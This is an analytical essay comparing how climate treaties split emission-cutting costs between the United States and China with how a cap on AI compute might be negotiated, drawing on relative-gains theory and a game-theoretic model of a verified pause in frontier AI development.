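# How sharing climate costs differs from capping AI compute between the United States and China

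## What does a climate treaty divide, and what would an AI compute cap divide?

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gas than any other two countries, and they also lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have negotiated shared rules on emissions since the early 1990s, but no treaty yet limits the computing power that either country may put into AI. Several writers who want international limits on AI have taken the climate treaties as a model. In both cases, the danger crosses borders, an agreement would mean little without these two countries, and China is poorer per person and industrialised later than the United States. If a limit on AI computing works like a limit on emissions, China can be expected to ask for lighter duties on the grounds that it is still developing, as it did in climate negotiations.

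### How the climate treaties divided duties

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays there for centuries, so a tonne from a power station in Shanxi warms Texas as much as a tonne from Houston does. Harm that falls on others as well as on whoever causes it is a shared externality. A country that pays to cut emissions bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each government would rather the others paid. Climate negotiators have to divide the cost, a task known as burden-sharing.

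The United Nations' *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC, 1992) described climate change as a common concern of humankind and attributed the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries. It adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every state must act, but states that are richer or have emitted more over time must do more. To apply the principle, the convention sorted countries into lists. Annex I named the industrialised countries, including those of the former Soviet bloc. Annex II named the richer members of Annex I, which, according to the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, must also help pay for developing countries' efforts. All other countries, including China, were "non-Annex I". The convention had no test for when a country had grown rich enough to change lists. *A Matter of principle* (van Schaik, Dams and colleagues,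 2025), a Dutch study of China's status, explains that countries classed themselves, and Singapore and Saudi Arabia, like China, have kept their developing-country status.

The United Nations' *Kyoto Protocol* (1997) set emissions limits only for countries in Annex I. Each of them received an "assigned amount" for 2008 to 2012, calculated as its 1990 emissions times a negotiated percentage, times five for the five years. A country that emitted 100 units in 1990 and had a percentage of 93 could emit 465 units over the period. The percentage was 92 for the European Community, 94 for Japan and 93 for the United States, which never ratified the treaty. Iceland's was 110, which allowed it to emit more than it had in 1990. China had no percentage, and Article 10 ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I.

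China could, however, sell reductions. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a buyer in a country with a target could pay for a cut in a country without one and count it toward the target at home. Van Schaik and colleagues report that Chinese projects produced 422 million of roughly 1.6 billion credits, some of them by fitting filters to factory pipes that leaked potent synthetic gases. The trade made sense because cutting a tonne of emissions has the same effect on the climate wherever it happens.

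The United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2015) replaced negotiated targets with plans that each party writes for itself, called "nationally determined contributions". Each party must submit a new and more ambitious plan every five years. The agreement still treats developed and developing countries differently, but in softer language. It says developed countries "should" lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, and only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. It also adds the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to the old principle of differentiation, which allows a country's duties to change as its circumstances change.

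China's duties have changed over time. In the 2018 talks on the Paris rulebook, China accepted common standards for all parties, with some flexibility for developing ones, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. In 2020 Xi Jinping announced that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would reach carbon neutrality by 2060. In November 2025 China added a target of cutting emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak.

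The UNFCCC secretariat's register, *China*, still lists the country as a non-Annex I party that ratified the Kyoto Protocol in August 2002 and the Paris Agreement in September 2016. China still has no obligation to provide climate finance. Whether this classification fits depends on the measure. China has been the largest annual emitter of carbon dioxide since 2006, and by 2022 it emitted more than twice as much as the United States, but van Schaik and colleagues rank it only 25th in emissions per person. Its economic output per person in 2024 was about €12,300, less than a third of the EU's.

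### What a compute cap would count

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running a model means having it answer questions or carry out tasks. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the number of seconds the run lasts. Ten thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that, would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days.

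Compute is easier to measure than a model's capabilities, which nobody can measure before the model exists and people disagree about afterwards. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, notes that cloud companies already meter, log and bill compute by the chip-hour, and compares this with measuring carbon at the smokestack. The industry is also large and physical, with data centres using about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Few actors matter in AI. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, the climate campaigner who writes as climatexai contrasts the billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI laboratories and a dozen or two relevant states, and thinks AI might be the more tractable problem for that reason.

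A compute cap can take three basic forms:

- **Per training run.** No single run may exceed a set number of FLOP. Developers remain free to do many smaller runs and to use finished models as much as they like.
- **Per country.** A ceiling applies to all the compute that a state's companies and agencies hold, or use within a period. They decide how to split it between training and running models.
- **Per number of chips.** Inspectors count hardware. This is the simplest to state, but a chip that does twice the work still counts as one unless the rule adjusts for performance.

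Negotiators would also have to choose between the same cap for both countries, different caps, and a freeze at present levels. A country that starts behind would see these as substantially different proposals.

Under Christoph's own scheme, a regulator would identify high-stakes training runs by their size and related signs of capability, then cap the total compute available for all such runs in a period. Developers would obtain tradable permits, and would need fewer per unit of compute if independent evaluators found their safeguards strong. In an invented example, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP if its safeguards earned a multiplier of 0.8, and for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the multiplier were 1.5. Revenue from permit auctions would fund audits and evaluation in countries that lack them, a form of burden-sharing familiar from climate policy.

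Trading permits works less well for compute than for carbon. Carbon credits can be traded across any border because emissions have the same effect on the climate wherever they occur. If a Californian company sold compute permits to one in Hangzhou, the world total would stay the same, but the capability would move to China, and that would matter to both governments.

### Limits that the comparison's own users admit

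Christoph warns against pushing the analogy too far: "Compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever the fuel was used for, but the same chips can train a system that reads X-rays or one that finds security flaws in a power grid's software. A cap on compute therefore limits both the benefits and the dangers.

climatexai makes a related concession. Nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas the benefits of AI are large and its builders actively pursue them, which makes restraint much harder to argue for. This undersells coal, which powered most of China's growth. Substitution seems the better way to put the difference. A country that closes a coal plant can get the same electricity from solar panels, and China has built an export industry on that fact: clean technology accounts for about a tenth of its economy, by van Schaik and colleagues'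 figures. Better algorithms can stretch a fixed stock of chips, but a state that gives up compute has no equivalent of the solar panel to buy.

An AI compute cap would probably also involve fewer major countries than a climate treaty. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*, which compares AI summits with climate summits, acknowledges that India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much in AI as they do in emissions. Having fewer parties should make bargaining easier, but it also leaves the two main rivals facing each other with fewer other countries involved. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* concedes that the United States and China may have less political will to limit themselves on AI than on climate, and reports a common American fear that more regulation at home would give Chinese firms an advantage.

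*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post by act65 (2025), draws the strongest contrast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The post ranks outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity as a whole. In the long run of climate change, mutual restraint scores 4 for all three, because mounting damage shrinks whatever a polluter gains by cheating. In the AGI case, mutual restraint scores 4 for humanity but only 3 for each player, because either could still reach 4 by racing ahead while the other held back. These rankings are assumptions, not evidence that governments see things this way. act65 also notes that the winner's 4 depends on being able to control what it has built. If racing makes loss of control likely, the winner's score falls towards 1 and the two players' interests start to converge.

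Writers who cite the Paris Agreement as a model for AI mostly want its procedure and say less about how it divides duties. Ana Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, calls for international governance with verification and shared oversight. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes voluntary commitments with peer accountability, because national interests and technological capacities may differ too much for a binding treaty. But under the Paris Agreement, states must submit goals and, as Harvard International Review points out, have no legal duty to meet them. Such self-set pledges look like a weaker tool for compute than for carbon, because a missed climate target slightly increases warming for everyone, while a country that exceeds its compute target may gain a lead over a rival that kept its word, and the rival bears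 the loss.

### Two forecasts of how China would bargain

These concessions lead to the security framing, which in its strongest form holds that China will judge any compute cap by its effect on China's safety and its power relative to the United States. The reasoning is that climate treaties divide a cost, and the harm they address depends on the world's total emissions, whoever produces them. A compute cap would instead ration an advantage, which depends on the gap between states. That gap matters most between near-equals, where a modest change in how much compute each may have could decide which of them leads in weapons, intelligence and industry. If this framing is right, Beijing would reject a cap that fixed China in second place, however generous its language about development, but could accept one that closed the gap, even if it didn't mention development.

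The rival claim is that China will ask for differentiated treatment, as it did on climate. On this view, limits must respect a later-developing country's right to grow and to have access to technology. In a compute agreement, that could mean a later start date, a higher ceiling to reflect China's population, or guaranteed access to chips. Van Schaik and colleagues note that China's status as a developing country brought it longer deadlines and access to funding under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They trace China's attachment to this status from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 through Zhou Enlai's appeal to Asian and African solidarity at the 1955 Bandung Conference. They conclude that Beijing sees the status as a matter of principle and part of the country's identity. If so, China is likely to invoke it in an AI negotiation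 too.

China could use, with little change, two arguments that others have already made. Harvard International Review quotes a United Nations comparison between AI and climate change, where costs fall unevenly and poorer countries need help. It also reports the fear that limits on AI would stop less-developed economies from catching up.

The two framings are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same demand. China could seek a higher ceiling as compensation for a late start or as a way to overtake a rival. It could object to American controls on chip exports because it claims a right to develop or because it does not want to depend on an adversary.

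### What it means for a framing to be relevant

Part of the disagreement is over what "relevant" means. A framing may be relevant because it affects the decision, because officials argue it in public to a particular audience, or because it determines which terms a government would accept. In climate negotiations, a framing can be relevant in one of these senses but not in the others.

In the early years of the UNFCCC, China wanted to protect its economic growth, so it refused any measure that might slow it and justified the refusal by the principle of differentiated responsibilities. Van Schaik and colleagues attribute its later turn towards climate action mainly to domestic concerns: dependence on imported fuel, public anger about dirty air, exposure to drought and extreme weather, and the commercial promise of clean technology. China's formal status was the same before and after, so it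 cannot explain the change. Their study rests on a literature review and eight background interviews, so it is only an informed reading of China's motives.

China aimed its public argument at the G77, the bloc of developing countries with which it negotiates on climate. When Xi says that China will always belong to the developing countries, he is mostly asking for those countries to have more weight in world institutions and reminding them that China has been on their side. The study finds no explicit demand for material benefits for China in these statements.

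The terms China would accept followed neither of these exactly. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, but it kept its developing-country status. The talks on China's entry to the organisation had gone similarly. From 1996 the European Union stopped insisting on the label and bargained sector by sector. China won exemptions in some areas and took on stricter obligations in others, including industrial subsidies and intellectual property. The United States disputed the label and met firm resistance. A compute agreement could follow the same course, with China insisting on a phrase about development that requires no concession from Washington, while the balance of power determines the ceiling.

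Each sense requires different evidence. The best guide to motive is conduct that requires China to give something up, especially when fairness and power favor different choices. Speeches and official texts show what China argues in public and whom it is addressing. Only offers that China has accepted or refused provide much evidence of the terms it would accept, and there have been few to observe on compute. A Chinese speech to African ministers about equal access to AI is poor evidence of which compute cap Beijing would sign. If Chinese negotiators never mention development to their American counterparts, the argument may still persuade governments in Addis Ababa or Jakarta.

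## When is limiting a rival harder than sharing a cost?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish the two problems. act65 assumed a ranking of the outcomes. If we instead calculate the payoffs from costs and benefits, we can see which cost or benefit causes the difficulty and whether money can remove it.

### A climate game for two countries

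Suppose two countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 and gives both countries a benefit of 2, because they share an atmosphere. If both cut, each gets 2 from its own cut and 2 from the other's, pays 3, and ends with 1. If neither cuts, each ends with 0. If only one cuts, it ends with −1, while the other free-rides and ends with 2.

Each country does better by 1 if it holds back, whatever the other does. So both hold back and get 0, though each would have gotten 1 if neither had held back. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

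Payments between countries can solve the problem of sharing climate costs. An emissions cut costs a country 3 and returns it 2, a net loss of 1, but the other country also gains 2. If the other country pays it 1.2 on condition that it cuts, the country that cuts ends up 0.2 ahead and the payer 0.8 ahead. Emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol worked on this principle.

Payments can also take poverty into account. Suppose the poorer country values each cut at only 1.5, because it has more urgent uses for the money, and the richer country values each at 2.5. When both cut, the poorer ends with 0 and the richer with 2. A payment of 1 would leave each with 1. Burden-sharing is the argument over the size of that payment. The poorer country would still do better by free-riding, which would bring it 1.5, but the richer country gains 2.5 from the poorer one's cut and could afford to pay more.

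Neither country in this game cares how well the other does.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalist scholars argued that states could cooperate without a world government, because institutions let them monitor one another and expect to deal with each other again. Joseph Grieco (1988) replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that these scholars had misunderstood realism. Realists argue that a state with no authority above it has to worry that a partner who gains more now will be a stronger adversary later, so it watches its relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with a rival.

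In a simple model, a deal's value to a state is the state's own gain minus k times the amount by which its rival gains more, where k measures how much the gap worries the state. If a deal brings one state 1 and its rival 2, the first state accepts when k is 0. When k is 1.5, the deal is worth 1 − 1.5 × (2 − 1) = −0.5 to that state, so it refuses even though the deal would have made it richer.

This worry need not make an even bargain less valuable. In the climate game, mutual cutting is still worth 1 at any k, because neither country pulls ahead. But when k is 1, the value of free-riding rises from 2 to 5, and the value of cutting alone falls from −1 to −4. Each country then has more to gain by cheating and more to lose if it keeps its word and the other doesn't.

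Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, used a formal model to show that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but much less among more than two. They also matter much less when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The first state in the uneven deal above would accept it in a world of ten states if the other eight gained nothing and the first state compared its gain with the average of the other nine. That average is 2/9, or about 0.22, so the deal would be worth 1 + 1.5 × 0.78, or about 2.2, to the first state.

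*Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) adds the political argument that a state can rarely make itself safer by refusing to trade when there are many powers and alliances shift. That was a reasonable view of the world just after the Cold War, but it gives little reason for optimism about limiting compute, because the United States and China are the two main rivals.

None of this explains why a state would care about the gap. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) criticized the two camps for assuming different preferences. In Powell's model, the concern comes from the constraints states face, above all whether a state can use its advantage against the loser. An essay at E-International Relations applies the same condition to war, arguing that cooperation becomes feasible where the losses from fighting would be large enough to prevent conflict. On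 this account, a state's security situation determines how much it cares about relative gains. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), uses Powell's later work to argue that the debate mistook this concern for a cause when it is an effect.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Powell's condition still seems the most useful one here because it can distinguish between subjects within the same relationship. China and the United States could care more about relative gains in compute than in carbon if a lead in compute, unlike a lead in emissions cuts, can become a means of coercion. Whether climate talks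 were free of such rivalry is an empirical question.

The 2024 blog post makes two further points that bear on AI. First, liberal arguments for cooperation depend on states dealing with each other repeatedly, so that a state that cheats today loses cooperation later. That deterrent disappears if one side can eliminate the other. Second, when states divide a fixed good, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, regardless of any goodwill that follows. The post's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. China kept what it held, and India got less than it wanted. An AI agreement would involve both shared and fixed goods, since both countries can survive but they cannot both be in control.

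### A model of a pause between rivals

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts survival and control into the same equations. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes as the starting point a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040. The model has a leader and a follower, and each government chooses either to pause its research on more capable AI or to advance in secret. Six quantities determine what each one gets:

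- **Y** is the value to a country of surviving, apart from any question of who is in control.
- **Z** is the extra value of being in control.
- **χ** (chi) is the country's share of control when neither side has broken away. The two shares add up to 1.
- **p₀, p₁ and p₂** are the chances of catastrophe, including loss of control over AI, when no country, one country or both countries advance.
- **c** is the cost of developing AI at full speed.
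- **d** is the cost of pausing.

The four possible results for a country are then:

- Both pause (cooperation): (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- It advances and the rival does not answer (breakout): (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- Both advance (race): (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- It pauses while the rival advances (waiting): (1 − p₁)Y − d

Gan's baseline sets Y at 1 and Z at 4, with equal shares of control, a development cost of 0.8 and a pause cost of 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both governments pause, 20 per cent if one breaks out and 40 per cent if they race. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each government. Breaking out while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, racing is worth 1.0, and pausing while the other breaks out is worth 0.6. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each government than a race, but each would do better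 still by cheating. Without inspections, they race.

Inspections change the sums. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a real secret programme, in findings per month, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough to act on. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that inspectors discover in time falls back to the race payoff of 1.0, because its rival restarts, while one that escapes gets 3.2. Cheating stops paying when

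m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)].

At the baseline, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterring cheating takes 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough because a 32 per cent chance of 1.0 and a 68 per cent chance of 3.2 give the cheat an average payoff of 2.5, the same as cooperating.

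Inspections also cost money, and neither government will spend more on them than the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's model, each country pays 27 for every unit of m. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so the most that either will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An honest pause is possible when deterring cheating takes no more monitoring than both sides will pay for. At the start it takes 0.032 findings a month, so an honest pause is possible.

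A government may want more than deterrence in this sense, because an attempted breakout would still succeed two times in three. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would take ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month, more than three times the rate either side would pay for.

The threat to restart must also be believable. Under Gan's condition, the control a country recovers by restarting must outweigh the added development cost and risk to survival. At the baseline, the recovered control is worth 1.2 and the added cost and risk total 0.8, so restarting is worthwhile.

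### What changes when control is worth nothing

The variations below, which are not Gan's, use other illustrative numbers in the same formulas to find out which factor makes the bargain difficult.

| Case | Cooperation | Breakout | Race | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Control worth nothing (Z = 0) | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Z = 0 and pausing costs 1.05 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
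| Z = 4, trailing side with 35 per cent of control | 1.96 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 |

In the first variation, control has no value. Cheating on a pause is then worth 0, and keeping to it is worth 0.7. Pausing is better even if the rival advances, because it is worth 0.6 and racing is worth −0.2. Neither side cheats, so the agreement needs no inspectors. The danger of catastrophe is the same as in the baseline, so the temptation to cheat there comes entirely from the value of control. With equal shares and the other baseline numbers, a breakout becomes worthwhile only once Z exceeds 2, twice the value of survival.

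A dilemma like the climate one returns if pausing is expensive. If Z stays at 0 but the pause cost rises to 1.05, as for a country that gives up a great deal of growth, Gan's assumption that pausing costs less than racing no longer holds. Cooperation is then worth −0.15 to a country, while carrying on as its rival pauses is worth 0, so it prefers to carry on. Because the obstacle is the cost of pausing, a payment of just over 0.15, made on condition that the country pauses, removes the temptation.

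If both countries face the high pause cost, each gains only 0.05 from a joint pause over a race, which is too little to fund the payment. If only the poorer country faces it, the richer one would pause anyway, and the poorer one's pause is worth 0.10 to the richer country because it lowers the chance of catastrophe. The richer country would not pay 0.15 for that out of self-interest, so other countries would have to contribute. With a pause cost of 0.95, the payment drops to just over 0.05, and the richer country could pay it and still gain. Compensation has the same limits in climate finance, where the payer's benefit also has to cover the payment.

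In the third variation, control is again worth 4, but the two sides expect to divide it 65 to 35. For the trailing power, which in AI compute is China, the value of cooperation falls to 1.96 and that of a race to 0.64, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. Its ξ rises to 0.66. Deterring it takes 0.055 findings a month even with the full 12-month window, but the agreement is worth only 1.32 more to it than a race, which is enough to justify only 0.049 findings a month. The deal therefore fails on the first day because of the trailing power. The leader has little temptation to cheat, since it gets 3.04 from cooperating and 3.2 from cheating.

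In these formulas, a country's development concerns enter mainly through d, the cost of pausing. Its security concerns enter through Z, the value of control, and χ, the country's share of it. The division is imperfect because control over advanced AI would presumably bring wealth too, but it allows a direct comparison of what compensation can do for each kind of concern.

Money helps in both cases. A payment of about 0.065 from the leader, on condition that the trailing side pauses, would get the 65:35 deal started, but it would not remove the temptation to cheat. That temptation, measured as the breakout payoff minus the cooperative payoff, is 0.7 for each side at the baseline, or 1.4 in total. At 65:35 it is 0.16 for the leader and 1.24 for the trailing side, so the total is still 1.4. A payment shifts temptation from one side to the other without reducing the total, because each side's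 breakout payoff contains the whole of Z while the two cooperative payoffs have to divide it. At least one side will always want to cheat, and only inspections can stop it. In the case of the expensive pause, one sufficient payment leaves neither side tempted, and inspectors need only confirm that the recipient did what it was paid to do.

Development costs still matter when control is at stake. If one country's pause cost rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and everything else stays at the baseline, deterring that country takes 0.051 findings a month, but it will pay for only 0.044. The deal then collapses over the kind of cost that climate negotiators know well. A payment of 0.15 from the other country restores it. If a Chinese negotiator asked for compensation for lost growth, that compensation could therefore decide whether an agreement happens, even between rivals, but the agreement would still need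 monitoring.

The terms that do reduce the temptation to break out change the benefits of cooperation. In Gan's variations, giving the leader 45 per cent of control instead of 50 lengthens the longest possible pause from 18.9 months to 25.7, while giving it 60 per cent shortens it to 2.9. But a larger share for the trailing side means that the leader gives up power, which it may not want to do whatever it is offered in return. A commitment by both sides to the same verified safety research is easier to offer. Because this research lowers the chance of catastrophe only while both comply, it raises the value of cooperation but not of a breakout, and the pause can last 25.5 months.

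### Why the time to respond runs out

The limit of 18.9 months comes from the response window, which shrinks during a pause. Gan assumes a follower six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which supplies 81 per cent of its early progress. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less and less to copy. With constant research speed a, a gap G, and diffusion that closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower draws level after

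(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

In the full model, where research speeds up over time, a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months before the follower catches up.

Gan's pause stops research on capabilities but lets the stock of chips keep growing, with compute doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips to run on. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, 8.6 if it cheated after complying for a year and 5.7 after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. The monitoring needed to deter cheating rises from 0.032 findings a month to 0.045 and then 0.067. At the baseline prices, both sides will pay for enough monitoring only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, and the catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

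How long the agreement can last is sensitive to the cost of inspection. Halving the cost keeps the agreement going to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The agreement lasts only to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a warning or compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

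This last result is encouraging for a compute cap. Growing compute shortens the window, so a cap that really held down the number of chips would make it shrink more slowly, while a pause on research alone would not. Hidden chips and better algorithms would each undo some of the benefit. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to make very capable systems possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

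The follower also catches up faster when the two countries are more alike. Gan keeps the follower six months behind but gives it the leader's compute, so it relies on its own research instead of diffusion. It then catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12.0, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No pause can start at the baseline cost, because the agreement needs a window of 6.9 months. At half that cost the agreement needs only 3.45 months, so a pause could start.

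When rivals have equal capability and equal compute, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Whether an agreement can work then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement works if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but an agreement can last until month 12.4 if it takes twelve months.

If a treaty followed the climate pattern and compensated the trailing country for limits on its AI industry, the obvious compensation would be chips or access to them. But chips would bring that country closer to the leader's compute and give the leader less time to respond. Cash would not have that effect, yet a trailing country that already distrusts the treaty would probably value chips more because they would narrow the gap, which is also why the leader would hesitate to send them.

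### What the numbers cannot show

The values of Y and Z are not based on evidence, and Gan states that the inputs are illustrative. The 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty between Washington and Beijing would last. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size: a shorter window needs more monitoring, and a side that expects little control has more reason to cheat.

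Whether a follower gains from cheating depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats the follower's breakout as successful once it passes the paused leader. But in the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader and still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top level of capability first, at month 39.6. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it to disable its rival's programme. If only the final lead counted, the follower in this example would have no reason to cheat. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement on this point in the wider literature. Some writers expect the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the world, while others think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

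The baseline follower is also probably weaker than China. Its own research moves only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. A country with a substantial chip stock and strong laboratories would be closer to the cases with shorter windows.

More danger does not always make agreement easier. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

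Gan's model simplifies diplomacy in several ways. Each government decides once per review period, inspectors never raise false alarms, and everyone sees what they find. Gan also assumes that the leader's own response window is 12 months. The two governments never renegotiate, although the prospect of renewal might help them cooperate. Even when the conditions for an honest pause hold, mutual racing is also a stable outcome, so the model can show that an agreement is possible but not that the two sides would reach it.

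The monitoring cost of 27 covers only resources such as inspectors and equipment, not the security risk of being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency that proves a state is complying can also endanger it. An inspector who measures the smoke from a power station learns little that would help an enemy. But an inspector who counts chips and audits training runs in a Chinese data centre learns where the machines are, what they can do and perhaps what the army uses them for, which would help anyone planning a cyberattack or an air strike. Less intrusive inspection would protect those secrets but leave more room to cheat. This trade-off is worse for AI because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They leave open whether states would accept the monitoring that a limit requires.

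Gan leaves out the harm from exposing data centres, but it is easy to add if it grows in proportion to monitoring. At the start of the baseline pause, the agreement survives as long as each unit of monitoring costs a country no more than 47. Resources account for 27 of that, so the agreement fails if either government puts the harm above 20 per unit. After a year of compliance, when deterrence needs more monitoring, the margin for this harm is less than 7.

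## Has rivalry for power been absent from climate bargaining?

In the two-country climate game, a payment solves the problem because neither government minds how much the other gains, but real governments may mind. If the United States and China fought over emissions partly because each feared the other's rise, climate differs less from AI than it first appears, and China's climate record becomes a better guide to how it would treat a compute cap.

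Scholars have typically modelled climate change as a problem of collective action, as Colgan, Green and Hale observe in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020), and such models usually leave out relative gains. Grundig (2006) considered relative gains by comparing cooperation on climate, ozone and trade, and Vezirgiannidou (2008) examined the American case in *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains*. Governments can exclude a country that cheats from a trade agreement, but not from the benefits of a cooler climate or a repaired ozone layer. Climate talks might therefore fail where trade talks succeed even if no government cared about relative gains. Ozone helps to separate this explanation from one based on relative gains, because the ozone treaty worked despite the same difficulty.

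Refusals are hard to interpret. In the earlier game, cutting alone leaves a country worse off, so it refuses whether or not it worries about the gap. A refusal points clearly to rivalry only when the country turns down a deal that would have left it better off.

### The Senate's complaint about China

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. It opposed any climate protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries without also scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period. In the resolution, the senators called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed" and listed job losses and "trade disadvantages" among the harms they expected.

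The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to Barrett, an economist writing in 1998, President Clinton said he would not submit the Kyoto Protocol without "meaningful participation" from key developing countries. Meeting the Kyoto target would also have had a real cost at home. By Barrett's figures, projected American emissions for 2000 were 104 per cent of their 1990 level and the target was 93 per cent, so the United States would have had to cut more than a tenth from the projected level.

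Much of this complaint can be explained without rivalry. If a steel mill in Ohio closes because a Chinese mill pays nothing for its carbon, the United States loses the jobs and the carbon is still emitted. A senator unconcerned about Chinese power would object to that. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98*, as introduced in June, listed China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea as examples of the 129 exempt countries. South Korea was a military ally and Mexico a free-trade partner. All five look like places where American factories might move, but only China was a plausible challenger to American power.

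The wording made either condition enough for rejection, so the Senate was also opposing a cheap treaty if it exempted China. That could reflect a concern about relative position, or equally a belief that a treaty without China would do little for the climate.

Colgan and colleagues describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that drive warming, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. This explanation does not involve national rivalry, and it fits the fact that Byrd represented a coal state.

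The ozone comparison also favours an explanation based on America's own costs. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol even though the treaty treated China more leniently. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States joined the ozone treaty but stayed out of the climate one because of the perceived costs and benefits of each. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, doubts that such calculations capture what moves governments. Timing also weakens the comparison, because few Americans saw China as a rival in 1987 and its lighter terms under Montreal would have worried them little. Orgland (2020), in the master's dissertation *Understanding the problem of relative gains in international climate change negotiations*, argues that relative gains help explain the troubles of the climate treaties and will matter more as American dominance fades. The second claim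 has held up better than the first, which is hard to establish from Kyoto because cost alone gave the United States enough reason to refuse.

By 2012, the United States was openly worried that a climate treaty would transfer enormous wealth to China. Anand, in *The Importance of Being Factual*, examined the market data and found little or no evidence for this. The fear still matters because payments are supposed to make the climate bargain possible, and a rival can spend a climate payment, or the money it frees, on weapons. Purdon (2014), in *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics*, argues that such transfers can provoke concern about relative gains, and that some states may hold resources back for future contingencies.

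In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". The bill targeted China's status in treaties and international organisations generally, so members were no longer objecting only to the cost of cutting American emissions. Rivalry explains this vote better than it does the 1997 vote. Still, according to Tech Policy Press, the dispute over China's developing-country label has never involved national security concerns as intense as those around AI.

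### How an emissions limit can become a limit on growth

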